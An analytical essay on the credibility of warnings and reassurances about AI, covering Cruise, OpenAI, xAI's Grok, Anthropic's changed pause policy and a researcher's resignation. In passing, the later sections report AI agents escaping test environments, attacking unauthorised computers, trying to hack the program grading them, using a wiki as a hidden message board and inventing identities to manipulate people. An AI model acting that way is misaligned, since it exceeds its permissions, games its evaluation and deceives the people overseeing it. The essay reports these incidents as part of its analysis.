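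General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. Those reasons are believable, and Cruise had been losing billions of dollars. Its cars had also got in the way of emergency vehicles, and in August 2023 the DMV made it halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The DMV might have suspended Cruise after the October crash even if the company had described it fully on the first day, though probably for less time.

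Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits in the same city and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. So regulators and passengers didn't turn against driverless cars in general. If Cruise's error also reduced trust in Waymo, the effect was too small to stop Waymo's growth.

### OpenAI and mental health

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT and could safely relax most of its restrictions. It planned, for example, to allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. Some users had become delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT, and in August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company.

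Thirteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares equal roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

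These figures don't clearly contradict Altman. Mitigating a problem means making it less severe, and on OpenAI's own test the share of bad responses fell from 23% to 9%. Many of the people in distress would have been so without ChatGPT. But a reader could easily have understood Altman to mean that the danger was over, particularly since he gave the mitigation as the reason for loosening the rules.

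Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times that people shouldn't take the company's word for it. He pointed out that OpenAI had published no earlier estimates. The objection is fair, because without them nobody outside the company could tell whether fewer users were in trouble than before.

The statement has had no documented consequences for OpenAI beyond this kind of criticism. Lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against the company in November 2025, four of them over suicides, but the events in those lawsuits took place before Altman's post. The suits arose from the alleged harm and would probably have been filed whatever he had said. Investors seemed untroubled. A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and in February 2026 the company announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion.

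A developer who claims to "mitigate" a problem is hard to prove wrong, much like an advocate who gives a warning without a date. If Altman had said that ChatGPT no longer gave dangerous answers to suicidal people, one bad transcript would have disproved it.

### xAI and sexualised images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children. On 14 January X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that the restriction applied to all users.

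Nine Reuters reporters then tested the separate Grok chatbot with clothed photos of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person in the photo had not consented.

| When they tested | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Late January 2026 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images. The announcement may therefore have been accurate about the account but misleading to anyone who took it to mean Grok no longer undressed people. The utility at Three Mile Island had similarly defended its claim of "cooling according to design". xAI did not admit a mistake, and answered Reuters's questions with a stock reply accusing the established media of lying.

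It is hard to say how much the announcement hurt xAI, because most of the official reaction came before it. In response to the images, Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. After the announcement, Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both citing steps X had taken or promised. So in the short run, the reassurance won back xAI's access to both countries, even though it was incomplete.

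Despite the announcement, the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, under a law that allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. xAI's financing still went ahead. The company announced $20 billion of new investment on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal. On 2 February, the day before Reuters published its tests, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what independent investors thought.

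### A promise that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's case is different because nobody caught it in a false statement. In 2023 it published a policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if their safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it weakened this to a commitment to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

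The original promise may have been sincere, and Anthropic announced the change itself. The change still gives listeners a reason to discount Anthropic's next promise, because a commitment to pause matters only when pausing is hard, and Anthropic dropped this one as competition made pausing harder. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's factual claims, since a company can abandon a plan under pressure and still report its test results honestly.

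On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They can't all have objected to the same thing. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

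The next day Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. With swings that large, nobody can isolate the effect of one statement on the price.

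Investors had become more cautious before the statement appeared. Pandey (2026) wrote in *AI's four colliding crises* on 14 November that Anthropic's projected valuation was about $600 billion below what investors had envisioned a few months earlier. Technology shares were also falling at the time, and there were doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, so the broken promise may not have contributed to the lower valuation.

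Withdrawing the promise may even have helped the share offering. A promise to stop developing a product under certain conditions is a risk to shareholders, and withdrawing it removes some of that risk. Investors could agree fully with the critics' complaint and still pay more for the shares, so the offering's success doesn't show that they thought Anthropic was safe.

### What the 2026 polls found

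Americans had a poor opinion of AI companies throughout 2026. The results below come from two Pew Research Center surveys, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and from a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026).

| Survey | Dates and sample | Subject | Result |
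|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Lange | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they had not |

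When Pew asked a broader question in November, 33% of American adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*).

Opinion in Europe seems similar. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted technology executives as well as the technology. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the biggest AI companies. These companies could still become less popular, since YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

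Low trust in AI companies also partly reflects a wider distrust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that, where AI was concerned, Americans on balance trusted themselves, their families and their friends, but distrusted every other person or institution in the survey, including news organisations.

### Why polls can't trace distrust to one reassurance

Public concern about AI rose before the Cruise crash and the OpenAI and xAI cases, so the dates don't support the conclusion that broken assurances destroyed the public's trust. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Those were the months after ChatGPT's release, when many people were trying such a system or hearing about one for the first time. Every reading since then has been between 50% and 52%.

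Answers to Gallup's question about whether businesses use AI responsibly follow a different pattern, but it fits no better. Trust rose for two years after 2023, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The fall may partly be a reaction to OpenAI or xAI, but Gallup asked about businesses in general, which includes a bank that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built it.

An average can also stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026. The share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and Democratic leaners and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and Republican leaners. Axios (2026) reports a similar split over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Both groups could have heard the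 same assurances and contradictions, so the change of president in 2025 is a more likely reason for the split than anything the companies said about safety.

Many people probably never heard the assurances. In a poll of about 1,800 people published by Tech Oversight (2026), 44% had no opinion of Altman, while 18% had none of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. People without an opinion of Altman are unlikely to have followed his claims about mental health closely enough to feel misled.

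People who did follow the news had many other reasons to distrust AI leaders. On 13 November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies, without mentioning any particular company, statement or event. That same week, Jensen Huang lost his job as head of the chip maker Nvidia after revelations about his private life. Pandey lists this alongside OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, anger about data centres, falling share prices and new films attacking technology executives. The Washington Times (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's poor reputation to its turn from a non-profit towards making money. Respondents could have rated AI leaders as untrustworthy for any of these reasons.

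Some distrust may come from believing what developers said. The Reuters/Ipsos poll took place shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of human extinction and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. According to Lange, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. If a company says the industry needs more safeguards, people who agree would probably tell a pollster that the industry hasn't done enough. Their answer would show that they found the developers' warnings credible, which is almost the opposite of a penalty for false reassurance.

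### People use what they don't trust

More than a billion people use AI, and the number has grown despite low trust. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Gottfried and colleagues note that the question's wording changed. In the last year of that period, when Altman made his statement about mental health, the share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44%. Lack of confidence in AI companies was the same at the beginning and the end.

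The two attitudes are compatible because they concern different things. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a work email only needs to believe that the email will be good enough, and they can read it before sending it. Among the adults in Pew's survey who used chatbots, about six in ten said this helped their productivity and one in ten said it hurt. Americans were also more likely to expect AI to harm society (40%) than to harm them personally (31%). A person who expects the harm to fall mostly on others would lose a useful tool and gain little protection if they stopped using chatbots.

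This gap between use and trust limits what a boycott could achieve. Customers are most likely to leave when the false assurance is about the product they are buying, such as a promise to keep their data private, and a rival offers something just as good.

### Regulators and courts

Cruise lost so much mainly because it needed permission to operate. The DMV could take its cars off the road within weeks, before any court had decided who was at fault. Companies that offer chatbots in the United States generally need no such permit, so if one gave an equally incomplete account of a chatbot failure, officials would have no permit to suspend. They would have to investigate or sue, which can take years.

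The law also treats the audiences differently. Cruise had a legal duty to report crashes, and lying to federal investigators is a crime. A misleading post on social media usually breaks no such duty, but it can still be illegal if it deceives customers. In 2022 an AI-based weapon scanner sold by Evolv failed to detect a seven-inch knife at a school, and a student was stabbed with it. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

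In that case the regulator made it possible for customers to penalize the company themselves by leaving. Before that, a school that stopped believing the advertising couldn't simply walk away from a multi-year contract.

Anthropic's public offering may have made false reassurance riskier for the company. A listed company has to disclose material risks to investors, who can sue if they lose money because it misled them. Such suits protect shareholders and not the public, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to check what its executives say about safety.

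American officials may soon have more power. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the federal government to play a major role in setting safety standards, and Pandey reports that Democrats planned a series of AI bills and hearings with executives after taking control of Congress in January 2027. If a new law required developers to report incidents, a company that left the worst part of an incident out of its report could face penalties like Cruise's.

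### Developers and advocates compared

| Case | Did the developer admit an error? | Cost linked to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Only after regulators had learned of the dragging | Permits, about $2.1 million in penalties, senior jobs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, and it is disputable whether there was one | Public criticism |
| xAI, 2026 | No | Critical coverage, possibly a tougher line from the European Commission |
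| Anthropic, 2026 | It announced the changed promise itself | Public criticism, more than 1,000 signatures |

Only Cruise clearly lost more than the people who had overclaimed about AI incidents. The other three mostly received criticism, as the MIT Sloan School did for its ransomware paper. These cases suggest that a false reassurance can hurt the speaker much more than an overclaim when the speaker holds a permit, owes a regulator the truth, and hides something about an injury, a position advocates are rarely in. They don't show that false reassurances always hurt more.

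Developers also have far more to lose than advocates, who have no $1.75 trillion valuation to protect and need no permit to keep speaking. But their wealth lets developers survive losses that would ruin a smaller organisation. Penalties of $2.1 million would close many campaign groups but were negligible for General Motors. A large developer can also hire lawyers, pay for an investigation of its own conduct and release a better product while the dispute goes on. An advocate who loses the confidence of one or two major donors may have no money left to repair the damage.

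General Motors could afford to keep Cruise going after the crash and did so for a year, but then decided that the robotaxi business was no longer worth the money. A parent company or investor can absorb the cost of a developer's false reassurance for as long as it expects the developer to be profitable, so a developer may survive an error during a boom that could ruin it if it were already falling behind.

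## Who could credibly sound a future alarm about AI?

An AI developer makes money when people think its products are safe, so listeners should learn more when it calls one dangerous than when it calls one safe. Psychologists have found that speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students the opinions of a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In *Causal inferences about communicators and their effect on opinion change*, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) had students read a politician's speech against a company that polluted a river. The speech changed more minds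 when students had learned that the politician favoured business, or was speaking to people who did.

Students seem to have reasoned that if self-interest couldn't explain the message, the facts probably did. The same reasoning may help explain why the plant managers gained trust when they shut down their own reactor over a faulty alarm.

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree is evidence of a worker's ability only if degrees are harder for less able workers to get, because otherwise everyone would get one. The same reasoning applies when a developer says it is delaying a product because of a danger. Suppose the delay costs the developer C and earns it B in goodwill. A developer that really fears the danger also values the lower risk, at V. An insincere developer will delay only if B is greater than C, while a sincere one will delay if B + V is greater than C. The delay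 is therefore good evidence of sincerity only when C is between B and B + V.

For example, if a delay costs $100 million and brings in $150 million of goodwill, a cynical company would delay too. If it brings in only $60 million, a company that delays anyway probably believes in the danger, though it could be mistaken.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It said people could use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might not be the right one. Journalists mostly reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

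OpenAI sold no products when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost no sales by waiting. It lost goodwill among researchers who expected open publication, but it got worldwide coverage for a research project. An insincere company might have done the same, so outsiders could learn little about OpenAI's motives from the staged release.

It is also unclear whether this was a false alarm. OpenAI had warned about what people might do with the model, and the staged release was a precaution. Machine-written spam and impersonation did become common once models improved, so the concern was probably early rather than foolish. But people who remember only the headlines and the uneventful release can easily cite the episode as a developer's false alarm.

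### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers saw the hazards but kept going because they expected a rival to go faster, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

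Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of the chance of extinction and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

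By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million. The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's post spread further because this time senior people inside the companies confirmed the story in the replies. That is plausible, though the break-in at Hugging Face had also given people a new reason to pay attention.

A 1968 experiment may explain why so many of Coxon's colleagues spoke up at once. Researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire (Grace, 2021). Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Coxon had written that executives expressed fear privately and chose sensible-sounding words for the press. Once he had spoken, his colleagues could agree without being the first to look frightened.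 Grace argues that groups usually overcome this paralysis gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment, rather than because of one decisive alarm.

The replies confirmed what people inside the companies believe, but not that the belief is right. They also may not have been independent. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a translation of an essay by Ian Duncan, argues that the people who assess AI risk and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. If colleagues formed their views by talking to each other, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

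### The attacks on Coxon

Critics mostly attacked Coxon's motives and connections. Elon Musk called the episode a psy-op, according to Huxiu. Yet on 12 September, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Musk and other heads of rival companies publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*).

Goertzel (2026), who also builds AI systems, made the most detailed case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a long-standing believer who had timed his resignation for effect, but thought the belief seemed heartfelt.

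If Goertzel is right about this history, Coxon's own opinion is less informative, because listeners shouldn't treat him as a neutral engineer whom the evidence converted. The history doesn't affect what Hubinger and Amodei said or reduce what Coxon gave up by resigning. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his, and the company went public that November. He also gained something, since he became famous and told Time that he wanted to work on informing the public about AI. But a researcher who cared mainly about money would probably have waited two months.

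Others objected to the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's posts, so he must have prepared the announcement with journalists, which is normal for someone who wants to be heard. Pirate Wires made a more serious accusation in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The post cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. If this allegation were proved, listeners would have a reason to doubt Coxon's factual claims, except those his colleagues confirmed.

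Coxon had also worked at Anthropic only briefly. Reports range from six weeks to four months, and if he started in July, as paddo says, it would be about ten weeks at most. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) nevertheless carried a headline about what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". He had said the three years covered both companies, so the exaggeration came from the headline, but critics could still use it against him.

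### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Coxon wrote that the fears inside AI companies were not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a sincere warning can still work as advertising. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, notes that investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful. A warning that AI could end civilisation also suggests that it can handle everyday office work. Jones makes a harsher version of the argument, objecting that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill anyone. Jones adds that the companies issuing these warnings keep their training data secret.

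The argument fits Coxon badly, because he had just given up his shares in the company he was supposedly promoting. It fits Amodei better, because he was preparing to sell shares to the public. But even people who still work for a developer say things that don't help sales. Hubinger's estimate that AI may kill everyone does suggest a powerful product, but his admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling such a system suggests an unfinished one, which is not something an advertiser would choose to say. Amodei also made his industry look dishonest when he said "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), though he may have hoped that his own company would look honest by comparison.

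Listeners can judge whether an AI company's warning is sincere partly by asking what a customer who believed it would do. A customer who believes that next year's model could take over the internet might still buy this year's, but one who learns that the current model ignores instructions and breaks into other companies' computers has a reason to cancel its contract. Warnings about faults in products already on sale are therefore better evidence of sincerity than warnings about how dangerously powerful future products will be.

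The sales-pitch argument also can't show that a danger isn't real. At most, it gives listeners a reason to ignore developers' warnings and look for other evidence.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei's agreement with Coxon required little sacrifice at first. Coxon had suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress. He did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Still, paddo complained that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that an earlier call from Anthropic was "a genuine call to slow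 down".

On 30 November Amodei announced a larger sacrifice, which was to put off pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

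*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models.

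| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
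| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |

The estimates in the last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model and so doesn't independently confirm its results. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the race to build superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wanted Anthropic to stop the car and thought its offer amounted to slowing to 85 km/h.

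These estimates show how much safety the delay adds, but Anthropic's credibility depends on how much the delay costs the company. If rivals gain six weeks on Anthropic, it could lose a lot of business even though the world gains three days. But investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That rise added roughly $130 billion, based on the company's valuation after its first day on the market.

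Even an insincere company would want to delay if delaying raises the share price, so the rise weakens the delay as evidence of sincerity. But one morning's trading is a poor measure of the delay's cost. Other news may have moved the shares, Amodei couldn't be sure beforehand how investors would react, and any customers lost to rivals would leave later. Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training. After both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the summer, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The delay will be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the evaluators Amodei promised confirm it and Anthropic keeps to it while a rival takes the lead.

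### Six possible sources

| Source | Interest | Access to evidence | Record | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Alarm attracts donors and attention | Mostly public information | Many warnings without dates | People already worried about AI |
| Developers | Sales favour reassurance, but talk of power attracts investors | The best, including unreleased models | They disclosed some incidents promptly and at least one late | Investors, officials, journalists |
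| Departing staff | They often give up money, but may gain a public career | Good, but soon out of date | Several similar resignations, most of them little noticed | Journalists, former colleagues |
| Independent evaluators | They need companies' cooperation | Good where a company allows it | Short | Officials, technical specialists |
| Academic scientists | Reputation and grants | Mostly released models | Long in other fields, divided about AI | The general public |
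| Governments | Safety, but also growth and rivalry with other countries | Potentially very good, if the law lets them demand it | Changes with politics | Almost everyone |

Developers would usually be the first to know about a dangerous model, but people can't rely on them to speak up. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this months before the public did. In July, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

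Independent evaluators can make up for a developer's silence only if the developer gives them access and lets them publish. One such group, METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may find it harder to get access next time, and people who know this may distrust its reassurances. For the same reason, its alarms should be especially believable. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access, which Amodei supports, would make evaluators' reassurances more believable too.

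Academic scientists have less access, but polls show that people trust independent experts far more than AI companies. Biologists drew on that kind of trust in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other American scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and postponed such work themselves. The epidemics that some people feared never came, and the US government relaxed its safety rules within a few years. The biologists kept their standing, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. This may be the best precedent for an AI researcher who fears losing credibility over a false alarm, though the biologists asked for only a short pause in their own field and had no competitors selling products.

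Governments can reach almost everyone and can order people to act, but their position can change quickly. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, President Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

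So a flat official dismissal lasted only 20 days. That should encourage anyone whose warning an official has rejected, but it doesn't show which warning, if any, changed Trump's mind. Executives, members of Congress and voters were pressing the issue, and competition with China could have justified a task force even if no one feared extinction. The change was also partial. In early November Trump accepted guardrails that didn't leave the United States far behind China, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

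Government scientists can be steadier than politicians. The UK's AI Security Institute publicly reported an incident in its own tests in which AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Such an admission gives people a reason to believe an agency when it reports problems with other organisations' testing.

None of the six has both full access and no stake in the answer, so the most believable alarm would probably come from several of them together. If an outside evaluator found a dangerous fault in a model, the developer confirmed it and withdrew the model from sale, and university scientists could reproduce the result, anyone who doubted the alarm would have to suppose that three groups with different interests had all made the same mistake. Advocates could still do the most to publicize it.

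### What helps a source stay believable

If a source gives probabilities, people can later check how accurate it was, but only if they received the forecast correctly. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huxiu's Chinese version changed this to the end of the century. Its readers would think Coxon's colleagues expected the danger up to 70 years later than they do. Sources can't prevent every mistranslation or careless headline, but they can put the probability, the date and any conditions in one short sentence and correct outlets that change it.

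Separating facts from forecasts helps the facts stay credible if the forecast fails. Amodei's September essay does this fairly well. It first reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei then forecasts that a swarm could take over the internet, and presents this as a personal worry. The account of the incident will still be true if September 2027 passes without such an attack.

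Describing the facts plainly also helps. Moody objects to calling AI agents "rogue" because the word makes a good headline but obscures what happened. It is alarming enough to say that agents left their test environment and broke into a company's servers, and nobody can accuse an advocate who says this of inventing a motive for the agents.

A reasonable listener forgives a source's mistakes much more readily when the source finds them first. An organisation could routinely post its corrections on a public page and send each one to everyone who received the original claim. Sending them matters because people who repeat a claim do not always pass on its withdrawal, as happened with the ransomware paper's 80% figure.

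Evidence that others can check proves a claim and also helps people justify acting on it. Grace compares it to a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. A hypochondriac who says they feel ill may get no sympathy, but they can show a doubter the reading. Similarly, an official who wants to act on a danger from AI can defend the decision by pointing to a test that others have repeated, rather than by defending the judgement of whoever raised the alarm. If the evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for making a weapon, a developer could show it to a few trusted outsiders and let them report what they found.

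Joint statements are most credible when the signatories would normally disagree. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. No single company's interest explains their agreement, but critics can say that the industry benefits from looking powerful or from rules that keep newcomers out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory from OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, the kind of language these critics distrust.

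A joint statement by Hubinger and Jones would be harder to dismiss. Jones dismisses the extinction forecasts but fears AI-built biological weapons. If both warned about those weapons and published the same evidence, neither a sales pitch nor a grudge against AI companies would explain the warning. But opponents can usually agree only on a narrow claim, so a joint statement may leave out what each of them fears most.

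### Do careful warnings move politics?

Some campaigners think this advice would make them ineffective. They argue that politicians respond to urgency, that a heavily qualified message gives politicians an excuse to wait, and that only technical specialists mind if an advocate sounds too certain. If only a few years are left to prevent a catastrophe, losing some credibility with specialists might be worth it.

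But an advocate can be uncertain about the danger and still make a definite demand, as in "There may be a one in ten chance that this kills us, so stop building it." Coxon's warning was of this type. He said that AI "could" kill everyone, and Hubinger supported him by giving a probability and admitting ignorance. Huxiu reports that more than 20 members of Congress then called for action, and paddo reports that Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell".

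Expressing uncertainty as a numerical range also seems to reduce trust less than campaigners fear. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, told people about matters such as unemployment, with or without saying how uncertain the figures were. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the source only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Those were estimates of present facts, so the result may not hold for forecasts of disaster.

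The campaigners are right that attention is not enough. Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, and the government's system for reviewing new models was still voluntary in September. Nobody can tell whether a more certain warning would have achieved more. But a law can take years to pass, and opponents will look for failed predictions at every stage. An advocate who predicts a disaster by a specific date may still need votes from Congress after that date has passed.
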